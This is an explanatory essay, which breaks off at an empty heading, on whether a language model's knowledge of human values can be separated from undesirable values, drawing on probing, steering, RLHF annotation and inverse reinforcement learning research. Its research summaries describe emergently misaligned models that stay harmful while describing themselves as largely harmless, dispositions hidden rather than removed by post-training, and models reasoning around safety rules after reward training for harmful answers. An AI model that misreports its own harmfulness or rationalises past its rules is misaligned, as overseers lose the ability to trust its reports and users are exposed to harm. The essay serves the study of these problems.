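# Separating a Language Model's Knowledge of Human Values from Its Undesirable Values

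## What it would mean to separate knowing values from having bad ones

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece, which it learns to do from an enormous body of human writing. That writing contains people's moral standards as well as their cruelty, prejudices and mistakes. Developers want a model that can tell a kind act from a cruel one, because otherwise it could neither give sound advice nor recognise a harmful request, but they don't want it to act cruelly. Whether they can have that knowledge without the cruelty depends on how the model stores and uses what it has learned, and on what "separate" means.

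A crime novel shows why a language model acquires knowledge of human values and undesirable values together. Suppose a swindler talks a widow out of her savings, and a detective later condemns him for it. To predict what both men say, a model has to represent the swindler's view that the widow is a fool who deserves to lose her money, and the detective's reasons for finding the theft contemptible. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a real example. An early-stage version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given the start of a story about Linda, who wants a job reference from her ex-colleague David. David turns out to want the same job, and the model ended the story with a lukewarm reference that hurt Linda's chances. The paper argues that to write this ending, the model has to represent what both characters believe and want, as well as the story's implied author.

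### How developers build a model and look inside it

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next piece of text over a very large corpus. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B the words "The ACLU fights for", and it continued in the first person plural, as if it were that civil liberties organisation. Given an opening about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, it wrote as if it were the Foundation. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training, which covers all later training, such as fine-tuning on example answers and training on people's preferences between answers. The post-trained Llama described both organisations from the outside.

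As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers called an activation. In Llama 3.1 8B the list has 4,096 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the points for cruel passages tend to lie to one side of the points for kind passages, the direction from one group to the other is a value direction. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) finds such directions by taking the difference between the average activation of answers that express a value and the average activation of answers that do not.

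A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read information from a model's activations. The probe in Tam's study learned from 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress. Given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, it scores the Republican one higher more than 93% of the time. A probe doesn't change the model. To steer the model, a researcher adds a direction to its activations as it runs, which pushes the text towards or away from a value. Ablation deletes only the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. In the crime novel example, a probe might flag the swindle as cruel, steering might make the swindler gentler, and ablation might remove the signal that distinguished cruel passages from kind ones.

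### Value knowledge and held values

Value knowledge lets a model say what people value and judge whether a case is good or bad by their standards. A held value guides the model's outputs when nobody has told it to express that value. A model shows value knowledge when it writes a convincing swindler, and a held value if it also suggests to a user, unasked, how to empty a grandmother's bank account. Whether a model could also care about a value in some richer sense is a separate dispute. Anthropic draws a similar distinction in its constitution for Claude, between sincere assertions, which express the model's own view, and performative ones, which belong to a role or exercise that both sides recognise as such.

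Tests of what a model knows about values and tests of which values it holds can give different results. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) built 15,000 multiple-choice questions from 3,000 Reddit posts asking for advice. Each option expressed a different one of ten basic human values, such as benevolence or power. To measure value knowledge, they named a value and asked for the action that fits it, and four leading models chose correctly 88.7% of the time. They also let ten models choose freely and compared the choices with the priorities that the same models reported on a standard values questionnaire. The correlation was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Human participants reached 0.41, so the mismatch is not unique to models, but it makes a questionnaire a poor guide to the values a model holds.

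Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) deliberately changed the values that models held in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three GPT-4.1 models of different sizes on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions. Such narrow training can make a model broadly harmful, an effect called emergent misalignment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average harmfulness of the models' worst answers rose from 0.07 to 0.71. The models still understood harm well enough to rate themselves as much more harmful than before. Fine-tuning on the correct answers then lowered the self-ratings from 0.62 to 0.14, but lowered harmfulness only from 0.71 to 0.43. The largest model nearly returned to its original behaviour, but the two smaller ones kept giving harmful answers while describing themselves as largely harmless.

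*The Evolutionary Origin of Values (2026)* disputes that the distinction applies to language models. It argues that a model that learns to imitate human argument takes over the values implicit in that argument, and that whatever selects the model's responses does not separate knowledge from values. On this view, a model asked for a plan to produce paperclips will draw on what it has learned about machinery and resources, but will never propose human flesh as a raw material. This is a plausible account of what usually happens. The trivia experiment gives it some support, since training on false facts also shifted the models' values, a kind of link that Marks and colleagues trace to the characters a model learns to imitate. But the same experiment fits poorly with the stronger claim that knowledge and values cannot be separated, because those models could still say that they were harmful after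 losing much of their disposition to avoid harm.

### Undesirable values and mistaken values

An undesirable value is one that developers or the public do not want the model to act on, such as a swindler's contempt for a widowed victim. A mistaken value is one that the people who hold it would reject with better information or more thought. The term also covers a false belief about what people value. Many values are both undesirable and mistaken, so the terms are easy to treat as synonyms.

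Opposition to marriage between Black and White people shows that a belief can be mistaken even when the public of the time doesn't find it undesirable. Gallup's *U.S. Approval of Interracial Marriage at New High of 94%* (2021) puts approval among US adults at 4% in 1958, 20% in 1968 and 94% in 2021. If someone had trained a language model in 1958, few people would have complained that it disapproved of such marriages, and approval would have seemed like the fault to correct.

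A swing in the polls does not by itself establish a mistake, because opinion can also shift when one generation replaces another. Gallup's figures by age are evidence that generational replacement was not the whole explanation here. Americans aged 50 and over in 2021 had been at least 20 in 1991, when no age group's approval exceeded 64%. In 2021, 91% of them approved, so many had probably changed their minds. It is a moral judgement to say they did so because they came to see the matter better, though few people would now contest it.

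Conversely, Anthropic does not want Claude, by default, to share personal opinions on contested political topics such as abortion, even though someone may hold such an opinion after long and well-informed thought. This norm of professional reticence does not imply that the opinion is right or wrong.

The distinction matters because a developer can check a model only for values that the developer recognizes as bad. It can list the values it does not want the model to act on, but the list will leave out the mistaken values of its own time, because those still look right to the people writing it. Anthropic acknowledges this problem when it says that it does not want to "force Claude's ethics to fit our own flaws and mistakes".

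### Four tests of separation

A claim to have separated a model's knowledge of human values from its bad values can mean at least four things, and each needs its own test.

- READABLE: an observer can read the model's judgement that something is bad apart from whether the model would do it.
- ADJUSTABLE: a developer can change the model's behaviour while its judgement stays accurate.
- REMOVABLE: the bad disposition is gone, and not merely hidden.
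- DURABLE: the change survives new situations and further training.

In the crime novel example, a model passes the READABLE test if a probe marks the robbery of the widow as wrong, whether or not the model would help a real swindler carry it out. It passes ADJUSTABLE if developers can stop it from helping real swindlers while it still writes the detective's speech correctly. To pass REMOVABLE, it must also be the case that no pressure or indirect cue brings the help back. The model can still know how swindlers think, since that is value knowledge and the novel needs it. It passes DURABLE if all this still holds both in settings the developers never tried and after another company has trained the model further for its own purposes.

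*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence that three open models pass the first test. At the end of a user's request, the models' activations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, even when the model went on to comply. A few positions later, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse. The researchers then asked the models whether harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, could cause harm. Steering along the harmfulness direction pushed the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction, which makes a model decline ordinary requests, left it at no. Fine-tuning the models to accept harmful instructions also had little effect on their internal judgement of harm. Developers want the opposite change in behaviour, but this result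 shows that behaviour can change without much change in judgement.

### Why a yes to one test does not carry over to the next

Finding information in a model's activations with a probe doesn't guarantee that we can use it to control the output. The computation that produces the output may not use the information in the form the probe found. *Interpretability without actionability (2026)* reports that models in a clinical setting made errors despite near-perfect internal representations of the relevant knowledge. The best of four correction methods, a form of steering, gave no net gain at standard strength and corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed errors at high strength. *Lagged Coupling (2026)* reports a similar gap over the course of training. Steering along directions taken from probes had no effect in 43 of 48 conditions and was counterproductive in four early ones. The clinical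 result concerns facts more than values, but the inference from being able to read something in a model to being able to control it is the same in both cases.

A model can also fail the other half of the ADJUSTABLE test, when its behaviour improves but its judgement gets worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3 70B on racial stereotypes. On direct questions, such as whether the model agreed that "black" goes with "revolver", biased answers fell from 49.6% in the base model to 8.1% after post-training. On an indirect task, in which the model matched "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver", biased pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where an unbiased model would score about 50%. In a smaller model of the same family, the researchers found that post-training had made the activations for "black" in such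 ambiguous contexts represent a colour more than a race. They suggest that this is why the model's trained caution was not triggered. Inserting activations that represented race reduced the bias from 97.3% to 71.2%. Post-training had improved the answers to direct questions but made the model less able to notice when race was at issue.

A model's old disposition may remain even when its behaviour changes and its judgement stays accurate, because post-training acts on what the model writes, and a model can stop expressing a disposition without losing it. Tam tested the post-trained Llama on 84 opening phrases about politics, history, science and everyday matters, and its text was balanced throughout. For example, it described the proposal neutrally when given "Medicare for All would", which the base model had continued with a prediction of disaster. The prompts' scores along the partisan direction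 shrank to less than a quarter of their former range, but the direction remained, and steering along it could still make the post-trained model's text more partisan. Tam also warns that inferring and amplifying a user's party identity can bring partisan text back.

That warning matters more here than the surviving direction. Any model that can describe partisans needs some representation of partisanship, so the direction alone may reflect only knowledge of values. Partisan text that returns when nobody has asked for it is better evidence of a hidden disposition. Tam's case involves a single small model, and steering sometimes pushed its text towards the wrong party, so the result shows that hiding can happen but not how common it is.

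Post-training can hide useful knowledge in the same way. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models with survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a post-trained model refused to answer, its internal probabilities for the possible answers often matched the survey better than its freely written response did.

Even if a developer removed a model's bad values, later training could bring them back. The model would keep its knowledge of values, and a model that can write the swindler already has much of what it would need to learn to act like him. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) show in *It's Just a Small Weapon* how fast later training can undo earlier training. They taught OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b a written set of rules, one of which forbids helping anyone to cause serious harm. They then applied reinforcement learning, which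 strengthens whatever outputs earn a reward, and rewarded harmful answers to requests that they had rewritten as maths problems. In the original model, which had not been taught the rules, the rate of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with the rules had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about level with the original. The experiment measures behaviour, so it doesn't show whether the rules had removed a disposition or only covered it, but the protection did not last in either case.

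The starting figure of 8% is also relevant to new situations, because the original model gave no harmful answers when the same kind of request came in plain words. The reasoning written before the harmful answers shows that training left the rule available to the models but changed how they used it. In 92% of cases, the models with the rules argued that the rules did not apply, for example because a shiv, an improvised knife, is "just a small weapon". The original model argued this way in only 34% of cases.

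Some of the effect survived, since the models with the rules lied barely more than the original on a separate honesty test. The earlier results that Khursheed and colleagues review are also mixed. Later training for capabilities only slightly weakened the effects of training against scheming, but a small share of conflicting examples erased the effects of another kind of alignment training.

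## Why human text does not mark which of its values are mistaken

All four tests of separation require someone to know which values a model should lose. The training text does not settle this, because people constantly judge one another's values in writing and their judgements conflict. In 1958 an American newspaper could have printed one letter that called interracial marriage a mistake and another that called opposition to it a mistake. A model that learns to predict both letters learns both judgements, with nothing to mark which one is right.

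A developer could instead ignore what people say about their values and look only at what they do, but that is even harder.

### The same behaviour fits opposite values

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether a machine could work out what people want by observing their behaviour. In this task, called inverse reinforcement learning, the machine looks for the reward that would explain the behaviour. Most methods assume that people do what is best for them, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so the machine has to infer those as well as what people want.

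The paper describes a person in two parts. A reward function, R, gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1 according to how much the person wants it. A planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, π = p(R), which lists what the person does in each situation. The planner contains all of the person's good sense and biases. The machine has to recover p and R from π. To make the task as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann give the machine the complete policy, so observing the person for longer would add nothing.

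Suppose a man passes a kiosk every morning and buys cigarettes. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for buying | Reward for walking past | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants cigarettes and acts on it | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | He buys |
| He wants to avoid cigarettes and does the opposite of what he wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | He buys |
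| He wants nothing and buys anyway | 0 | 0 | Ignores the reward | He buys |

Most people would offer a fourth explanation, that the man enjoys smoking but also wants to stay healthy, and that his addiction makes him give too little weight to his health. This fits his purchases, but no better than the other three explanations do. We couldn't determine which is right by observing more of his behaviour. If he also buys nicotine patches, we can keep the second explanation by adding that he wants to avoid patches. Every possible reward function fits his behaviour, because we can pair it with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward is.

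Which explanation is right matters to anyone who wants to help him, but a record of what he does cannot settle it. A helpful machine would hand him cigarettes if his purchase expresses his values, as the first explanation holds, but would hide them if the purchase is a mistake, as the second holds.

### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This principle seems like it should rule out the explanation that a man always does the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue as follows.

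1. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour also generate it, since running p on R gives π. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself.
2. The three explanations in the table add almost nothing to π. In the first, for example, the reward is 1 for whatever the man does and 0 for everything else, and "take the highest reward" needs only a few lines of code. All three are therefore close to the minimum length.
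3. Every explanation has a twin of about the same length with the opposite reward. Let −p be the planner that flips the sign of a reward and then does what p would do, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R) = π. The twin costs only two minus signs.
4. The explanation that people find reasonable is probably longer, because it contains information that π lacks, such as how much of each purchase is due to addiction and how much to enjoyment.

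The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which the paper supports with informal arguments, such as the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. But the third step is enough of a problem without the fourth, because even if the reasonable explanation were the shortest of all, its twin, which gets everything the man wants backwards, would be about as short.

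A machine might infer someone's values better by looking at how they reach a decision. The paper gives the example of Alice, who holds a strong poker hand against Bob, who is playing very confidently. She calls, matching his bet so that the two compare cards. Perhaps she wants his money and infers from her cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to flatter him by losing, and infers from his confidence that he will probably beat her. These opposite motives lead to the same call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether she used the cards or Bob's manner to estimate her chances. But the observer would need to know what the program's variables stand for, and anyone who reads values from a language model's activations faces the same difficulty.

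### Whether language models supply the missing assumptions

People often agree about what someone wants and whether that person is making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a roughly sensible decision. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone.

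The computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether the result matters in practice. He argued that when the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by accident. Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied that he himself had tried to lose chess games to his young daughter, without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. To tell the two cases apart, an observer has to know that Kasparov was playing a public match for $700,000. The observer also has to know what public matches and money mean to people, because real dollars and Monopoly dollars are both coloured pieces of paper.

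Armstrong then argued that language models can fill this gap. Human writing is full of remarks about what people want and where they go wrong, so a model that learns from it also absorbs the writers' normative assumptions. He tested this on GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. It answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the match, but that in a game against his daughter he probably cared more about encouraging her. Armstrong cautioned that the model's words would have to refer to the right things in the world, and that the model would have to extend ideas such as human flourishing sensibly to situations nobody has yet described.

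The reply succeeds against the theorem because a language model has much more evidence than behaviour alone. But chess is an easy case, since nearly everyone who wrote about these games would agree about Kasparov's motives, whereas writers disagree about the smoker. A health leaflet describes an addict who would stop if he could, a cigarette advertisement describes a man enjoying himself, and a libertarian columnist describes an adult who knows the risks and has made his choice. A model learns all three sets of assumptions and can judge the smoker as any of these writers would, because the prediction task rewards it for matching each writer, whether or not the writer is right.

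The paper's evidence suggests that such disagreement is common. It cites a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Agreement would not solve the problem either, because a model trained in 1958 would have learned the consensus against interracial marriage as readily as the assumption that champions want to win.

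### Prejudice in the statistics of ordinary words

Well before today's chatbots existed, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) found that models learn prejudice together with the ordinary meanings of words. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program works out these numbers from the words that tend to appear near it, so words that people use in similar ways have similar lists.

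To look for prejudice in these lists, they adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair words. A program has no comparable reaction time, so the researchers measured how similar two lists of numbers are. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The test needs two sets of target words, such as European-American and African-American first names, and two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant words (A) and unpleasant words (B). Each name, w, then gets a score:

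s(w, A, B) = average similarity of w to the words in A − average similarity of w to the words in B

The test adds up the scores in each set of names and subtracts one total from the other. To see whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers reshuffle the names between the two sets and check how often a random split gives a difference at least as large. European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African-American names were. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) reports the same pattern with larger lists of emotional words.

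The same embeddings reproduced people's harmless attitudes towards flowers and insects, and also reflected the actual distribution of men and women across careers. So a preference, a fact and a prejudice all appeared as the same kind of association. Deleting every strong association would remove all three, and someone who wanted to delete only the prejudice would already have to know which one it was.

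*Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes the biases people state openly with those they reveal without meaning to. An embedding of this kind also gives a word the same numbers in a racist pamphlet as in a book that condemns racism. A modern language model computes its activations from the whole passage, so it can represent the difference. The 2017 result therefore shows that a program can pick up prejudice from ordinary text without anyone setting out to teach it, but not that a modern model must confuse prejudice with meaning.

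### Four standards for calling a value mistaken

If the text doesn't establish which values are mistaken, someone has to choose a standard for judging them. The main candidates are majority opinion, reflection by the people who hold the values, expert judgement and a developer's written rules.

Majority opinion is easy to measure, but using it to identify mistaken values would classify any unpopular view as mistaken. In 1958, this standard would have classified approval of interracial marriage as mistaken, because few Americans approved of it.

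Judging a value by what its holder would think on reflection comes closer to what people usually mean by a mistake. If the smoker would wish to stop after thinking calmly about the risks, then smoking is a mistake by his own standards. But nobody can observe the result of reflection that hasn't happened, and the result may depend on how the person reflects. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of the questions changed how people assessed their own values. They also note that philosophers' proposals for where reflection should end all remain vague and disputed.

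Expert judgement is most reliable on the factual beliefs behind a value. A doctor can tell a smoker what cigarettes do to his lungs, but has no special authority on how much pleasure is worth a year of life. Outsiders can read and criticise written rules, though the rules still contain any mistakes their writers fail to notice.

Developers often apply such standards through annotators, people they hire to compare a model's answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators rank the answers, a second model learns to predict the rankings, and developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model predicts would rank highly. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play.

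- **Extension:** Annotators judge as the developers would, and the developers can overrule them. Coyne's example is InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from 2022, whose researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. They used 75% agreement with their own judgements as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators.
- **Evidence:** Annotators tell the developers something they don't know. This can be a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or the community's view, such as whether people find a word offensive.
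- **Authority:** Annotators act as a small legislature. They represent the public, and their decision gives the developers a reason to act even if the developers disagree with it.

The same votes mean different things in these roles. Suppose a developer in 1958 asked 25 typical American adults whether a model should speak well of interracial marriage, and one said yes. Under extension, the developer could dismiss that vote as an error, or side with it and dismiss the other 24. As evidence of public opinion, the finding is that one in 25 said yes. Under authority, the majority would normally win. But if the question is whether such marriages harm anyone, the one dissenter may be right, and the developer should ask people well placed to know, such as couples in these marriages. Coyne similarly argues that evidence about harm requires a diverse group of annotators more than a proportional one.

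Problems arise when developers mix these roles without noticing. A representative panel no longer represents the public if developers drop the members who disagree with them. Vague instructions have a similar effect. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that this leaves them to guess whether to follow company policy, community standards or their own views. Written principles don't fully avoid this problem, because in constitution-based training the model interprets them using what it learned from its pretraining text.

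None of the three roles captures the holder's own reflection, because annotators normally report what they think now. Coyne also argues that the evidence model does not apply where reasonable people persistently disagree and no independent standard settles the matter. In such cases, a developer can still decide that a language model should not act on a value, but it would be more accurate to call the value undesirable than mistaken.

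Researchers rarely say which standard they have in mind. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% did not say which group's values a system should follow. The 82% figure is partly due to how the reviewers chose the papers. They started from four influential works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in their titles, and collected papers that cited them. The other percentages are also rough. The reviewers' ratings of whether a paper defined values matched 75% of the time, but their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

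Still, relying on preferences is a problem for anyone trying to find mistaken values. If a preference counts as a value, then the smoker values cigarettes and there is no mistake to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and deeper values. A record of the preference alone leaves out the reasons someone would need to examine to see whether it rests on an error. They propose that AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of an assistant, and that everyone with a stake should negotiate those norms. This would let people agree on how an assistant should treat a smoker without first agreeing on whether smoking is a mistake, but it wouldn't tell a developer which of the values in the text are mistaken.

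### Whose opinions models reflect

Even if nobody chooses a standard, a model's answers will be closer to some people's views than to others'. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared the answers of ten commercial models with those of 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel. They asked each model 47 questions about values and opinions from the European Social Survey, repeating each question 20 times and using the most common answer. They then left out eight questions that some models would not answer.

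To score each question, they divide the distance between the person's answer and the model's by the number of options, then subtract the result from 1. If a person picks 2 on a five-point scale and the model picks 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75. We can learn little from these averages alone, because a model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale would score at least 0.6 with everyone. The differences between groups are more informative, although a group could also score higher because its members favour middling answers. The models' answers were closer to those of people who were richer, more educated and from more Western countries. A person's country alone explained about as much of the variation in scores as all 15 social characteristics in the study combined, including education, income and religion.

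This does not show whether richer or more educated people have better or worse values, or whether the tilt comes from the pretraining text or from post-training. The researchers also asked their questions only in English, and *Speak vs. Know* (2026) notes that such measurements are highly sensitive to how researchers ask. More fundamentally, *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) warns that a model may endorse a value in a survey and still write text that reflects a different one. Huang and colleagues found only a weak correlation between models' questionnaire answers and their choices, which suggests that this is a real concern. The researchers' results are therefore better evidence about the opinions models state than about the values they hold.

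Models can also be wrong about what people think. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared real survey responses with those of models that simulated the respondents. In one large survey, people's political views explained about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, but 60–69% in the models' simulated answers. For confidence in banks, the figure was about 1.5% among real people and up to 67% in the models. A developer who chose public opinion as the standard would therefore do better to survey the public than to ask a model what people think.

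## How value judgements are read from a pretrained model's activations

A survey records a model's answer, but not what the model computed about the question before answering. Surveys are even less informative for base models, which continue text in whatever voice the text suggests. Researchers therefore look for value judgements in the activations. They have found that base models distinguish much of what people call right from what people call wrong before any post-training. How much this finding shows depends on the method.

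### From two averages to a direction

Suppose a researcher wants a direction for kindness. She collects sentences that express it, such as "He gave the beggar his coat", and similar ones that don't, such as "He gave the beggar a kick". She runs each sentence through the model and records its activation at one layer, either at the last piece of text or averaged over the whole sentence. She then averages the activations of the kind sentences, averages those of the unkind ones, and subtracts the second average from the first. Anything the two groups share, such as the beggar, cancels out. Finally, she divides the difference by its length, so that the direction has length 1:

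v = (a − b) / |a − b|

Here a is the average activation for texts that express the value, b is the average for the contrasting texts, and |a − b| is the length of the difference between them. A new text with activation h gets the score

s = h · v

which means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. The higher the score, the further the text lies towards the kind sentences.

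Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the average is (3, 1) for the kind sentences and (−1, 1) for the unkind ones. The difference is (4, 0), and dividing it by its length, 4, gives v = (1, 0). The second number doesn't affect the score, because it averages 1 in both groups. A text with activation (2, 3) scores 2 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 2. The kind average scores 3 and the unkind average scores −1, so the text's score is closer to the kind average's.

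The researcher can also use v to change an activation while the model runs:

| Operation | Formula | What (2, 3) becomes | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, with strength α = 3 | h + αv | (5, 3) | 5 |
| Ablation | h − (h · v)v | (0, 3) | 0 |
| Flip | h − 2(h · v)v | (−2, 3) | −2 |

Ablation subtracts the component along v once. Every text then has a score of 0, so kind and unkind texts no longer differ along v. The flip subtracts the component twice, which reverses the sign of the score.

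A score of 0 may not be neutral. In this example, the midpoint between the two averages scores 1, so an ablated text ends up nearer to the unkind average than to the kind one. Flipping the kind average turns (3, 1) into (−3, 1), which goes past the unkind average. If the researcher measured every activation from the midpoint instead, the flip would swap the two averages exactly.

A direction's meaning depends on the texts being contrasted. If all the kind sentences were set in hospitals and all the unkind ones in prisons, the direction would partly record the setting. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Values, Different Languages?*, point out that value representations often mix with language, topic and style. To study twelve Chinese social values, they therefore built dilemmas with two possible actions, one upholding the value and one violating it, so that both sides of the comparison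 share a scenario. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, compared moral violations with breaches of convention. Without such a comparison, a direction for immorality might only mark behaviour that people find out of place.

Researchers also commonly train a probe to tell the two groups apart and use its weights as the direction. Another common method is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the activations vary most. It needs no labels, but researchers must then check whether the direction is related to the value.

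### Early evidence from BERT and text embeddings

Researchers first used principal components to look for morality in BERT, an early Google language model trained to fill in missing words. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) reported in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* that a single direction in BERT's embedding space captures a moral score for actions. "Biases" is a fair word because such a direction reflects the norms of the society that wrote the training text, whether or not those norms are sound.

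In *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings*, Freire, Tan and Emmons (2023), researchers at the AI safety organisation FAR AI, tried a harder test on newer models. They used a dataset of about 23,000 pairs of everyday situations, with human judgements of which one is more pleasant. In one pair, someone buys a toothbrush whose bristles either feel soft or hurt the gums. The researchers put both situations in one prompt, made a second prompt with the order swapped, and took the difference between the two prompts' embeddings. With embeddings from OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the first principal component of these differences identified the more pleasant situation 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, fine-tuned on the dataset's labelled examples, reached 74.6%.

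The method still needed some human judgements as labels, because principal component analysis finds a line without determining which end is pleasant. Armstrong and Mindermann described a similar problem, in which an explanation of someone's behaviour fits equally well with all its rewards reversed.

The 73.7% figure also somewhat overstates typical performance, because it was the best result among many combinations of model and prompt, and a prompt that helped one model could hurt another. When the researchers analysed situations one at a time instead of in pairs, the best accuracy was 68.4%. text-embedding-ada-002 turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared, so the result is only indirect evidence about base models that continue text. Pleasantness also differs from moral rightness, since a swindler may enjoy spending stolen savings.

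### Probing base models

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) publishes its OLMo base models along with copies saved during pretraining, which makes a more direct test possible. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes on the small OLMo-2 1B model. One dataset had 240 pairs of sentences that differed in a single word, such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". After only 4,000 training steps, probes could distinguish the two kinds of sentence with about 95% accuracy. But a simple classifier based only on which words each sentence contained reached 86%, so most of the probes' accuracy could come from vocabulary.

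Reblitz-Richardson therefore wrote 200 harder pairs, which keep the verb and change one or two mild words. For example, a girl lies to her parents either to "protect" her younger brother or to "humiliate" him. The pairs fall into four types, depending on whether the change affects the motive, the person acted on, the consequence or the roles. The main test trains a probe on three types and applies it to the fourth, which shares almost none of their contrasting words. In the finished base model, the probe was right 84.8% of the time on average, compared with 59.8% for the classifier that saw only words. This was close to the 85.8% it reached on new pairs from types it had trained on. Even on the roles type, where, for example, a judge accepts a gift to free either an innocent or a guilty prisoner, it was right 81% of the time.

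This ability appeared early in pretraining. Accuracy on the held-out type was close to chance in the first saved copy. It rose mostly between steps 2,000 and 9,000, then stayed at around 82% through the last saved copy, at step 36,000.

The comparison with a word classifier rules out memorised words, but the probe could still be detecting pleasant words in general. The classifier treats "safe" and "protect" as unrelated, whereas a language model represents similar words in similar ways, as even Caliskan and colleagues' much simpler embeddings did. A probe could therefore learn to detect pleasant words from one type of pair and apply this to another. But in some pairs the moral side has the less pleasant word, such as giving the last loaf of bread to a "hungry" stranger rather than a "wealthy" one. The probe reached at least 80% on every type of pair left out of its training, so pleasant wording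 is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Yu and colleagues tested more and larger models: seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the post-trained version of each. They studied five of the concerns into which moral foundations theory divides human morality: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used roughly 1,300 one-sentence scenarios to compute a direction for each concern, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled.

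In all 35 combinations of base model and concern, at least one layer separated moral text from the baseline of social conventions. The separation was sometimes slight, and the researchers report only that the AUC exceeded 0.55 in every case. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen moral text scores higher than a randomly chosen baseline text, so 0.5 would mean no separation. Picking the best layer for each combination also makes the results look better than a typical layer's. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the directions pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers on average.

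Simple differences in wording are unlikely to explain the result. The categories had similar average lengths, between about 12 and 15 words. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, breaches of convention averaged +0.01, loyalty scenarios +0.21 and authority scenarios −0.19, so a direction that tracked only negative tone would not fit all five concerns. The study shows that some moral information is widespread among base models, but the OLMo experiment is better evidence that one small model can combine words into a moral judgement.

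Moral information is therefore present before post-training, which rearranges it in ways that depend on the model. In Yu and colleagues' study, post-training made care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B, but made all five concerns harder to separate in Qwen2.5 7B. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), Reblitz-Richardson followed a set of moral directions through 25 saved copies of the larger OLMo-3 7B. After 1,000 steps of pretraining, their cosine similarity to the directions in the final base version was 0.869, and it rose to 0.999 by the end. The first stage of post-training, fine-tuning on example answers, turned the directions by about 40 degrees, and later stages hardly moved them. A researcher who uses a base model's probe on the assistant version should thus expect a weaker reading, even if a newly trained probe would work well.

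### What a probe does not show

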